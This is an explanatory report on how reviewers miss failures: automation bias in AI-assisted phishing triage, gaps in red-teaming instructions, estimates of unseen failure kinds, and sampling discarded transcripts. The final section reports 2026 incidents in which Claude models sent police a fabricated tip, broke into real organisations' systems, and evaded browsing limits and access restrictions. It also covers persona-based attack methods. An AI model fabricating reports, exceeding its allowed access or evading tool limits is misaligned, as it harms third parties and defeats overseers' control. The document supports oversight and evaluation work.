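The emails came from a pool of only 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of which were malicious. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono created errors for analysts to catch by reversing its verdict on some emails and attaching a plausible explanation. Each queue held five malicious emails, one of them marked "safe", and 20 safe emails, one of them marked "malicious". This gave the agent a precision and recall of 80%, close to what Microsoft had measured on large internal samples.

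The agent's perfect score on the original pool is weak evidence about its recall. An agent that misses 24% of malicious emails would still catch all 11 about 5% of the time (0.76^11 ≈ 0.05).

### Where the speed came from

In the trial's headline result, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. This figure compares the control group's work on all emails with the aware group's work on flagged emails only. The aware group judged all 25 emails, but Bono left out those the agent had called safe because the product closes them automatically. The figure also assumes the agent makes no mistakes. With 80% precision and recall, it falls to 5.0, and if malicious emails make up 20% of the queue instead of 12%, it falls to 3.1.

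By the same calculation, the shorter, sorted queue accounts for about 83% of the headline gain for the blind group, and the verdicts and explanations account for 17%. In the original pool, an analyst without the agent has to open about 8.5 emails for every malicious one, whereas a perfect filter leaves only malicious emails.

Showing people a verdict did not clearly save time by itself. The aware group took 50.5 minutes to finish the full queue and the control group took 56.9, but that difference could easily be due to chance. (The paper labels its times as seconds, but they make sense only as minutes.) The aware group spent longer on each malicious email, averaging 2.8 minutes compared with the control group's 1.9.

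Bono calculates the aware group's malicious emails found per minute as

(precision × share of flagged malicious emails that analysts confirm) / (average minutes per flagged email)

This formula does not include the agent's recall, so an agent that missed half of all malicious emails would score as well as one that missed none, as long as flagged emails kept arriving. Ndichu and colleagues recommend comparing alert filters at a fixed miss rate, which avoids this problem.

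Bono concludes that the productivity gain came at no cost in protection, but the evidence for that is weak. The control group found 79% of malicious emails. With an agent at 80% recall and the "safe" emails closed unread, the aware group would find 70%, because it confirmed 88% of the malicious emails that the agent flagged:

0.80 × 0.88 ≈ 0.70

Adjusting for the analysts' experience narrows the gap in recall to four percentage points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.497). But Bono wanted to test whether recall stayed within about three points of manual work. The reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 15 points worse to 8 points better, so the trial can't show whether it did.

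### What analysts did with the agent's mistakes

Automation bias occurs when people accept a tool's error that they would have caught on their own. The planted errors make this bias measurable because the control group judged the same emails without seeing any verdict.

| Agent's verdict | Correct answer | Aware group answered "malicious" | Control group answered "malicious" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
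| Malicious (planted error) | Safe | 54% | 48% |
| Safe | Safe | 14% | 35% |
| Safe (planted error) | Malicious | 54% | 83% |

Each analyst had one malicious email that the agent had labeled safe. About 26 of the 56 analysts in the aware group (46%) missed theirs, compared with about nine of the 52 in the control group (17%). The difference is 29 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 17 points.

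Overall accuracy would hide this effect. When the rows are weighted by how often each kind of email appeared, the aware group was right about 83% of the time and the control group about 68%. Seeing the verdicts prevented many false alarms on safe emails, which made up most of the queue, but it made analysts nearly three times as likely to miss the malicious email that the agent had missed.

Some of that increase may come from the order of the emails. The aware group always saw the planted miss after the five flagged emails, while the control group could see it at any point. The blind group saw the emails in the same order as the aware group but without the verdicts, so its miss rate would separate the effect of the order from the effect of the verdicts, but the paper doesn't report it.

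The planted misses were also emails that the agent had correctly identified as malicious. Emails that the agent genuinely misses are probably harder for people too, so both groups might miss more of them. All of these results come from the same 11 malicious emails.

Bono argues that analysts did not accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts uncritically, because they spent longer on those emails and accepted false alarms only slightly more often than the control group. That may be right, but they still accepted more than half of the planted false alarms. Because each person saw only one, the trial could not rule out a 25-percentage-point increase in the acceptance rate.

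### Should reviewers close "safe" items unread?

Bono recommends closing emails without human review when the agent labels them safe, reasoning that analysts will mostly agree with the agent anyway. But analysts agreed partly because they could see the agent's verdict. The control group caught 83% of the planted misses, so the results also support letting analysts read these emails with the verdict hidden.

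Suppose a red-team collection contains 50 real problems, and a tool with 80% recall flags 40 of them and misses ten. If the other proportions match the trial, the collection has 250 items, and the tool flags 50 in total and leaves 200 unflagged. This table applies the trial's miss rates, reading times and false-alarm rates to those 200.

| What reviewers do with the 200 unflagged items | Real problems lost, out of 10 | Time | False alarms |
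|---|---|---|---|
| Close them unread | 10 | None | 0 |
| Read them with the verdict visible | 4.6 | 6.2 hours | 27 |
| Read them without the verdict | 1.7 | 7.9 hours | 67 |

Of the 4.6 problems that reviewers would miss with the verdict visible, they would miss 1.7 even without seeing it. The other 2.9 are due to automation bias, if the order of the emails had no effect. Reviewers would also wrongly dismiss about five of the 40 problems that the tool flagged. If they closed the unflagged emails unread, they would miss the other 10 problems too, for a total of about 15 out of 50.

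Finding a real problem would take much longer in the unflagged items than in the flagged ones. At the aware group's pace, reviewers would finish the 50 flagged items in just over two hours and confirm a real problem about every four minutes. In the unflagged items, they would find one about every 57 minutes without the verdict, or every 69 minutes with it. They would also have to sort out the extra false alarms. Bono's results suggest that a team with only an afternoon should read the flagged items first.

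The value of eight more hours depends on which problems the tool missed. If all ten are near-copies of attacks it flagged, closing them unread loses nothing important. If the tool missed them because they share a feature it handles badly, such as an unusual language, closing them could remove a whole kind of failure from the report. A phishing centre may get another chance to catch an email when a second employee reports it, but no one is likely to report a closed transcript again.

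The tool's recall matters just as much. Closing items unread would lose between one and two of the 50 problems at the miss rate of the redesigned system that Tsegai and colleagues tested, but about 20 at that of the best of their five ordinary approaches. A team can't choose sensibly between these policies until it has measured its own tool on its own transcripts.

Reading everything also becomes unrealistic when problems are rare. At a base rate of 3%, the 50 problems would be spread over almost 1,700 items. Reading the unflagged ones without a verdict would take about 65 hours at the trial's pace, and a long agent run takes much longer to read than an email.

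### Hiding the verdict on a sample

A compromise is to close most unflagged items unread but have people judge a random sample without seeing the tool's verdict. In the example, a sample of 40 out of 200 would take about an hour and a half and contain about two of the ten missed problems. Reviewers would find at least one missed problem about five times in six, compared with about two times in three if they could see the verdict. The sample would recover few of the missed problems, but finding a single serious one is a good reason to improve the tool or read more of the unflagged items.

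Even with the label hidden, reviewers can infer the tool's verdict if they know that a batch contains only unflagged items, and they may skim it as a result. The team should mix in some flagged items and shuffle the order, which also removes any effect of always seeing the flagged ones first. The flagged items may also offset the low-prevalence effect by adding more real problems to the batch.

Once reviewers have recorded a judgement, the software could show them the verdict and let them change their minds. That might keep some of the aware group's reduction in false alarms. Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, cite research in which delaying an AI's output reduced over-reliance, but note that the delay can also lead people to ignore good advice. If the software kept both answers, the team could count how often reviewers changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing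 the verdict.

### Do explanations protect against a wrong verdict?

The aware group had an explanation for every verdict and still missed nearly half of the planted errors. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports a similar result from work closer to AI evaluation, in which human raters judged sentences with help from an AI model. Raters who saw the model's judgement, evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided raters on the sentences the model had got wrong. This analysis covered only sentences where the model's confidence was fairly low, which are the ones a team would most want a person to check. Showing raters two contrasting judgements seemed to reduce the problem, so a scanner might do better to present the case for and against a finding.

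Confident wording can also sway people. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) had 34 people without security expertise classify emails and 24 others look for intrusions in network records. Both groups did some of the work alone and the rest with a language model. In the email task, the odds that people followed the model's answer were nearly five times as high when it was definite as when it was hedged.

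The same study shows why people may still be better off with help. Across both tasks, participants corrected a wrong answer after good advice in 28 cases, ignored good advice in 14, and gave up a right answer after bad advice in eight. In the intrusion task, their recall rose from 59% alone to 75% with the model's help, while the model alone reached 50%. Each participant judged only two records alone and then two with the model, so practice may explain some of the gain.

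The style of explanation may matter too. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2025) had 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students classify simulated alerts, with four alerts for each of four kinds of explanation.

| Explanation shown | Accuracy | Seconds per alert | Self-reported trust (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence level only | 65% | 18.4 | 54.2 |
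| Short written reason | 71% | 16.7 | 62.7 |
| What would have changed the verdict | 78% | 21.2 | 71.4 |
| Confidence level, with more detail on request | 82% | 19.1 | 77.9 |

Written reasons were the quickest to use, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. Explanations of what would have changed the verdict took more time and effort, which may be why they led to better decisions. For a transcript, such an explanation might be that the scanner would have flagged the run if the file had been confidential, and a reviewer can then check whether the file was confidential.

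Rajhans's study had no group working without AI, so it can't show that any of these explanations are better than no tool. It also doesn't separate cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong, so it can't test for automation bias. Explanations may not help in daily work. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites a study of a deployed explanation tool that analysts seldom used and that did not improve their accuracy.

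### AI assistance in working security centres

Trials don't show what analysts do when nobody has planted errors for them, and field evidence is scarce. Ndichu and colleagues classify only a small number of the 87 core studies in their survey as tests in real operations.

Singh and colleagues analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at eSentire, a security company, sent to GPT-4 over ten months from May 2023. About 31% were about computer commands, often asking what a command did, and 22% asked for help with writing. Only about 4% asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. The researchers conclude that analysts want evidence and prefer to decide for themselves.

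That is one plausible reading, but the model had little basis for a verdict because it had no access to the company's internal systems and analysts were not allowed to give it confidential data. Its explanations of commands also often pointed out suspicious behaviour, which could influence an analyst's decision even when the analyst had not asked for a verdict. Use grew over the ten months, but the study did not measure whether analysts became faster or more accurate.

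A newer study, *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), examined an AI assistant that does much more of the work. Two of the researchers spent 14 months as analysts in a university's security centre and built the assistant, which gathers evidence on an alert and drafts the closing report. Six experienced analysts then used it on 108 tickets they chose themselves.

Analysts reused at least part of the draft in 98 tickets and agreed with its verdict in 72. They deleted its recommended action in 34. Banstola and colleagues see this as a sign that analysts did not trust the companion blindly, and mention one who caught an invented web address by asking where it had come from.

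Less reassuringly, the published counts imply that analysts made the verdict less serious in 34 of the 36 tickets where they changed it, and more serious in two. They accepted all 38 of the companion's "benign" verdicts. Many of the downgrades had a good reason, such as 15 alerts about a kind of network tunnel that students often set up. The 38 accepted verdicts may all have been right too, but nobody checked them independently. The analysts clearly questioned alarming verdicts, but it is unknown whether they would have caught a wrong "benign" one, which is where the aware group in the phishing trial did badly.

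Analysts' use of the companion depended on evidence they could check quickly. In its first four weeks, they used it on only three tickets. After it began attaching screenshots of the pages it had looked up, they used it on the other 105. A screenshot proves that a lookup returned a certain result, which guards against made-up results, but it can't show that the companion looked in the right place.

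Analysts' own estimates of the time they saved are hard to confirm. One analyst thought the companion saved ten minutes per ticket. That analyst's median time with it was 20.6 minutes, compared with earlier estimates of eight minutes for a routine ticket by hand and 20 to 30 for a complex one. Two others had median times of 7.6 and 9.9 minutes, below or at the bottom of their estimates for manual work. The recorded times include interruptions, and no one timed comparable tickets without the companion. Similarly, in Tariq and colleagues' intrusion task, 90% of participants rated the experience as good or excellent and half said it had significantly improved their efficiency, but the study measured only their accuracy.

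Practitioners worry about relying on these tools too much. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations, who generally rated over-reliance as the most serious of five risks the researchers presented. One described the change in their concerns as "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." A few admitted that they did not always check a model's output, citing reasons such as time pressure, fatigue and growing familiarity. These are perceptions, not measurements, but they are consistent with the results of the phishing trial.

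One manager described how analysts could gradually stop checking a tool's work without ever deciding to. Because the tool works well, an analyst skips one review to save effort, then another, until the model is making most of the decisions. Hour-long experiments can't detect such a gradual change. A red team could watch for it by occasionally planting a wrong "safe" verdict in the ordinary queue, as Bono did, and recording whether reviewers catch fewer of them over the months.

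## How can reviewers tell what testing and review have not covered?

A short list of findings may mean that a system has few weaknesses. It may also mean that nobody tried the attacks that would have exposed more (a testing gap), or that reviewers missed failures recorded in the transcripts (a review gap). Reading more transcripts can close a review gap but does little to close a testing gap, because the missing failures are not in any transcript. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns that a claim about a model's safety cannot be sounder than the evaluation behind it.

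### What the instructions tell people to attack

Red-teamers mostly attack what their instructions mention, so the instructions are a good place to start looking for testing gaps. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer et al., November 2026) reviewed 228 past exercises and methods, 38 with human attackers and 190 automated. The instructions varied along thirteen dimensions. Some covered any bad behaviour, while others named a single risk and listed its subcategories. Some never defined what counted as harmful. Two teams testing the same system for the same harm could give their attackers almost entirely different directions.

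The researchers then measured how much such differences matter. They took five instruction texts that Anthropic, Meta, the South Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and UK AISI had written for human red-teamers. A language model rewrote each text for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. For physical harm, the broad version targeted physical harm in general, the narrower one loss of life, and the specific one loss of life by a particular method. An attacking model wrote 100 prompts from each version and automatically refined them against each of five open-weight models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. A judge model scored the 20,812 valid replies.

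| Harm named in the instructions | Broad | Narrower | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical harm | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological harm | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

More detailed instructions lowered the attack success rate for two of the harms. For physical harm on GLM-5.2, the largest target, the rate fell from 13.9% with broad instructions to 5.1% with narrower ones. The researchers think naming a severe harm triggered the model's refusals, which broader prompts avoided. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions worked best.

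Success rates varied with three other properties of the instructions. Short instructions succeeded 18.0% of the time, medium-length ones 14.9%, and long ones 19.2%. Instructions with worked examples succeeded 21.7% of the time, compared with 14.4% for those without. Instructions that defined harm succeeded 15.1% of the time, compared with 18.7% for those that didn't.

The evidence for these three is weaker because the researchers observed them rather than varying them. Every version of a text kept the original's examples and definitions, so the comparison is between texts from a few organisations and texts from a few others, which also differ in many other ways. Deleting a definition of harm on this evidence would be unwise, because reviewers need it later to label transcripts consistently, whatever its effect on the attackers.

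According to the paper's statistical model, changing the kind of harm typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, and changing the target model typically shifted them by a factor of 1.31. Both estimates are imprecise because the study covered only three harms and five targets. The main patterns held when a leading commercial model replaced the attacker or the target. But every attacker was a language model following texts written for people, and people may respond to those texts differently.

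### A high success rate can hide a narrow search

Feffer and colleagues conclude that coverage is largely a design decision, and that an exercise can't certify the absence of harms it didn't test for. They are right, but the success rates don't establish this. Suppose one set of instructions produces 22 successes in 100 attacks, all variations on a single trick, and another produces 14 successes across nine kinds of failure. The second set gives the developer far more to fix despite its lower success rate. The study did not count kinds of failure, so it can't show which instructions led to the broadest search. Worked examples could even raise the success rate while narrowing the search, since they give attackers a pattern to copy.

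In *STAR* (2024), an earlier framework from Google DeepMind, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues tried to control the breadth of testing by assembling each red-teamer's instructions from parameters, such as the rule to break, the topic, the use case and the demographic group the attack should concern. They reported better coverage of the possible risks at no extra cost. The main benefit for a reviewer is that the plan becomes a grid. Five rules, six topics and four use cases make 120 combinations, and a team can see which of them it has tried twice and which it has never tried. The grid doesn't show whether a parameter is missing. If nobody thought to vary the language of the conversation, the team could fill every cell using only attacks in English.

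*STAR* also changed how people judged the results. When two annotators gave very different ratings, a third read their ratings and reasons before adding their own. Weidinger and colleagues called this arbitration and treated the disagreement as information. This fits later evidence that successful attacks are concentrated among disputed replies. They also had members of a demographic group judge attacks on that group, and found them more sensitive to the harm than other annotators.

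In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) tried to broaden testing by varying the attackers' identities. Their baseline was RainbowPlus, an automated method that rewrites a set of starting prompts using fixed lists of risks and attack styles. They added personas by having a model rewrite each prompt as someone else might, such as a political strategist or a yoga instructor. They tested nine versions of the method on six models. Personas raised the attack success rate and left the prompts about as varied as before, but the size of the gain depended on the persona and how the method applied it.

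The diversity scores measure how much the prompts differ from one another and from the originals, but not whether they expose different failures. Two prompts with hardly a word in common may exploit the same weakness, so a varied set of attacks can still produce few distinct findings. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rewrote the prompts, judged the replies and was one of the six targets, so some of the gain could reflect that model's particular criteria for a successful attack.

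Deng and colleagues also watched 11 industry practitioners write their own personas and work with the system's suggestions. The suggestions led people to attacks they said they would not have thought of. People who wrote a persona in the first person were more reluctant to escalate towards harmful content. If that reluctance is common among human red-teamers, it leaves a testing gap that reviewers would not find by reading the testers' instructions.

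### Estimating how many kinds of failure are still unseen

Even without a grid, the findings contain a clue about what is missing. Suppose reviewers have sorted 400 findings into 60 kinds. They have seen 24 kinds once, 12 twice, and the rest more often.

Take any one of the 400 findings and ask whether its kind appears among the other 399. For 24 of them it doesn't. Those 24 would have looked new if they had come last, so the chance that the next finding is of a new kind is about

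24 / 400 = 6%

This is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Ecologists use it to judge how much of a habitat's wildlife a survey has missed.

The ecological statistician Anne Chao proposed a companion formula in 1984 for the number of kinds not yet seen:

unseen kinds ≥ (kinds seen once)² / (2 × kinds seen twice) = 24² / (2 × 12) = 24

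To see why the formula works, suppose some rare kinds of failure each turn up once, on average, in 400 findings. About as many of them will be missed by chance as will appear exactly once, and half as many will appear twice. The counts above match that pattern, with 24 kinds seen once and 12 seen twice, so about 24 should have been missed. If some kinds are much rarer than others, more than 24 will have been missed, which is why the formula gives a minimum. The system therefore has at least about 84 kinds of failure that this exercise could find.

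The same reasoning helps reviewers decide whether to continue. If the 24 unseen kinds are equally likely, each has about a 63% chance of appearing in another 400 findings, so doubling the exercise would reveal roughly 15 of them. The estimate doesn't measure how serious they are.

Both formulas depend on how reviewers count. Near-copies of an attack aren't independent evidence, so counting them separately makes an exercise look more complete than it is. Suppose half of the 400 findings are near-copies, and removing them turns six of the kinds seen twice into kinds seen once. If nothing else changes, the chance of a new kind rises to 30 / 200, or 15%, and the minimum number unseen rises to 30² / (2 × 6) = 75. Broad categories have a similar effect. If a reviewer files every odd case under the nearest existing kind, the single sightings that the estimate depends on disappear and the exercise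 looks finished.

Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applied these estimates to software testing. It treated each input that a fuzzer generates as one sighting and each new behaviour of the program as a species, which let testers estimate what they would gain by running the fuzzer for longer. But many fuzzers build new inputs from old ones that reached unfamiliar parts of the program. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) showed that the ordinary estimates are then far too optimistic, so a tester who trusted them could stop a campaign that should run many times longer. Contestants who adapt to a model's replies and automated attackers that refine their prompts also build on earlier attempts, so a red team should probably expect the same bias.

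Instructions that steer every test the same way cause a worse error. Suppose testers look only for physical harm and continue until every kind of failure they have found has appeared at least twice. Because no kind has been seen only once, the estimated chance of finding a new kind is zero. That may be a fair forecast for more testing under the same instructions, but it doesn't apply to psychological harm, which the tests had almost no chance of revealing however long they ran. The counts would be the same whether or not such failures exist.

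A team can check for this by changing the instructions and seeing whether new kinds appear faster than predicted. If the estimate was 6% and three of the first ten findings under new instructions are new kinds, the earlier testing was narrow. Alternatively, two groups can work separately from different instructions. If one finds 40 kinds, the other finds 30 and they share 20, then the second group independently found half of the first group's kinds. It has presumably found about half of all the kinds too, which gives a total of

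40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Reviewers can estimate how many problems remain undiscovered by comparing the lists of two groups that searched separately. If the groups have found 50 problems between them and the overlap between their lists suggests a total of about 60, about ten remain. Ecologists count fish the same way, by marking one catch and checking how many marked fish turn up in the next. The estimate will be too low if both groups tend to miss the same problems, because their lists will then overlap more than they should.

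Tests can also produce a kind of failure that never reaches the list, because a judge doesn't flag it or reviewers don't recognise it. The counts can't distinguish this from a testing gap, so someone has to read transcripts that the review screened out.

### Sampling what the review discarded

Lawyers can badly overestimate how much of the relevant material a search has found. When a document review ends, they have a standard check, called an elusion test, in which they read a random sample of the discarded documents for anything relevant. The test estimates elusion, the share of discarded documents that are relevant.

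Suppose a red team has closed 10,000 transcripts as harmless, and people read a random 300 of them without finding a problem. If a share p of the discarded transcripts contained problems, the chance of drawing 300 clean ones would be about

(1 − p)^300

That falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so at 95% confidence, the 10,000 could still contain up to about 100 problems. When a sample contains no problems, dividing three by the sample size approximates this upper limit on the problem rate. Finding even one problem raises the limit considerably.

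| Problems in the sample of 300 | Best estimate for all 10,000 | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | About 100 |
| 1 | 33 | About 160 |
| 3 | 100 | About 260 |

Whether 100 missed problems would be acceptable depends on how many the team found. If reviewers had confirmed 400 problems in the transcripts they kept, recall would be at least 400 / 500, or 80%. If they had confirmed 30, recall could be as low as 30 / 130, or 23%, even with the same clean sample.

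Low elusion therefore does not prove that a search was good. Grossman and Cormack give an extreme example in their 2013 glossary of computer-assisted legal review. A search of a million documents, 10,000 of which are relevant, returns 1,000 irrelevant ones. Only about 1% of the remaining documents are relevant, so elusion is low even though the search found nothing relevant. A red team should report estimated recall next to elusion, especially when failures are rare.

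The calculation also assumes that the people reading the sample catch every problem in it. In the phishing trial, analysts who saw no verdict caught 83% of the malicious emails that the tool had supposedly missed. At that rate, the limit of 100 rises to about 120. People reading long agent runs may well catch a smaller share.

Reading a larger sample improves the chance of finding rare problems only slowly. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten problems hidden among 10,000 transcripts, the team would have to read about 2,600 of them. If some transcripts seem riskier, such as those from runs in which the agent could reach the internet, the team can sample them more heavily and weight the results afterwards. An elusion test is good at exposing failures that the tool routinely misses, but it is poor at finding a single catastrophic run and can't cover transcripts that the team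 doesn't know it has.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic ran into most of these difficulties in 2026, in evaluations and internal use of its Claude models. As in red-teaming, the company had to find rare failures in a large number of transcripts, though not all of these cases were red-team exercises and the central one had no attacker.

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, it used a form to send the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about having seen someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police first learned of the tip in October, when Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam.

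Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's report and TechCrunch's coverage, says the tip was discovered on 28 September. It had gone unnoticed for 72 days. *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report, says Anthropic found this and the other cases in a review of model activity that it had begun in July.

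| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude sends the false tip |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models broke out of a test environment |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic begins reviewing cybersecurity tests and finds three break-ins |
| August | Anthropic discovers that the review missed some transcripts, which contain a fourth |
| 9 September | Anthropic reports the fourth break-in and a scan of 481 million transcripts |
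| 28 September | Anthropic discovers the tip |
| 7 or 8 October | Anthropic tells the police |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report |

Anthropic began its July review after another company's disclosure gave it something specific to look for. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations in six of the 141,006 runs where it could have reached the internet, or about one run in 23,500. The earliest of the six dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything, and the company acknowledged that it and its testing partner could have reviewed the transcripts more thoroughly.

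The false tip came from a web-browsing task five days before that review began. The review covered cybersecurity tests, so reviewers would not have found the tip by reading those 141,006 runs more carefully.

The review was incomplete even for the tests it was meant to cover. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had relied on an AI agent's search to save time, and the search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and discovered a fourth break-in from January. An elusion test on the original runs would not have found the missing transcripts, because it would have sampled only from transcripts already on the list. Before sampling, a team should therefore compare its list of transcripts with an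 independent record, such as the bills or logs for every test it ran.

Anthropic then widened its search, scanning about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known break-ins again and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding all four incidents is encouraging but weak evidence of high recall. A scan with only a 47% chance of catching each incident would still catch all four about one time in 20. The four also resembled one another, since all came from tests built by the same partner. At this scale, random sampling could not rule out a large number of missed problems. The first scan left about 472 million transcripts unflagged, and if people had read a random 30,000 of them without finding a problem, up to about 47,000 problems could still have remained. For failures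 this rare, it is more practical to plant varied examples in the collection and check whether the scan finds them, although this tests only for failures that somebody has imagined.

The severity threshold also matters. Anthropic discovered the false tip less than three weeks after publishing the September result. That result was not necessarily wrong, because Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) rates the October cases as significantly less severe than the break-ins. If the wide search included the run in which the tip was sent, Claude may have read it and judged it too minor to report. If it did not, the list of transcripts was still incomplete. Readers might easily have taken the September statement to mean that nothing else was wrong.

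The October report groups the new cases into four types. Claude submitted sensitive forms, ran commands on outside servers by exploiting a basic software flaw, got around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its browsing tool. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

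Two earlier weaknesses help to explain why such things could go unnoticed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (late August 2026) says that the company's monitoring work had overlooked evaluations. Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. If a team samples one transcript in ten, a failure that happens once has a 90% chance of escaping review, however good the scanner is.

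The instructions also left a gap. Bot Mutiny recounts that Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. A scanner checking the run against those rules might have found no violation, and a reviewer using the same list could have passed it too. The people who wrote the rules had not foreseen the failure, so it was both a testing gap and a review gap.

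Reviewers can also miss problems that have been flagged. The August post describes a separate problem in training, where automated monitors flagged faulty environments and human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the flags as false alarms. An elusion test should therefore include items that people have read and closed, as well as those that nobody opened.

Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works. It has also built tools that blocked all the October cases in testing. Because the company already knew about those cases when it tested the tools, the result is weak evidence that they would catch new kinds of failure. A fairer test would use failures the tools' builders have never seen, ideally planted by people outside the team.
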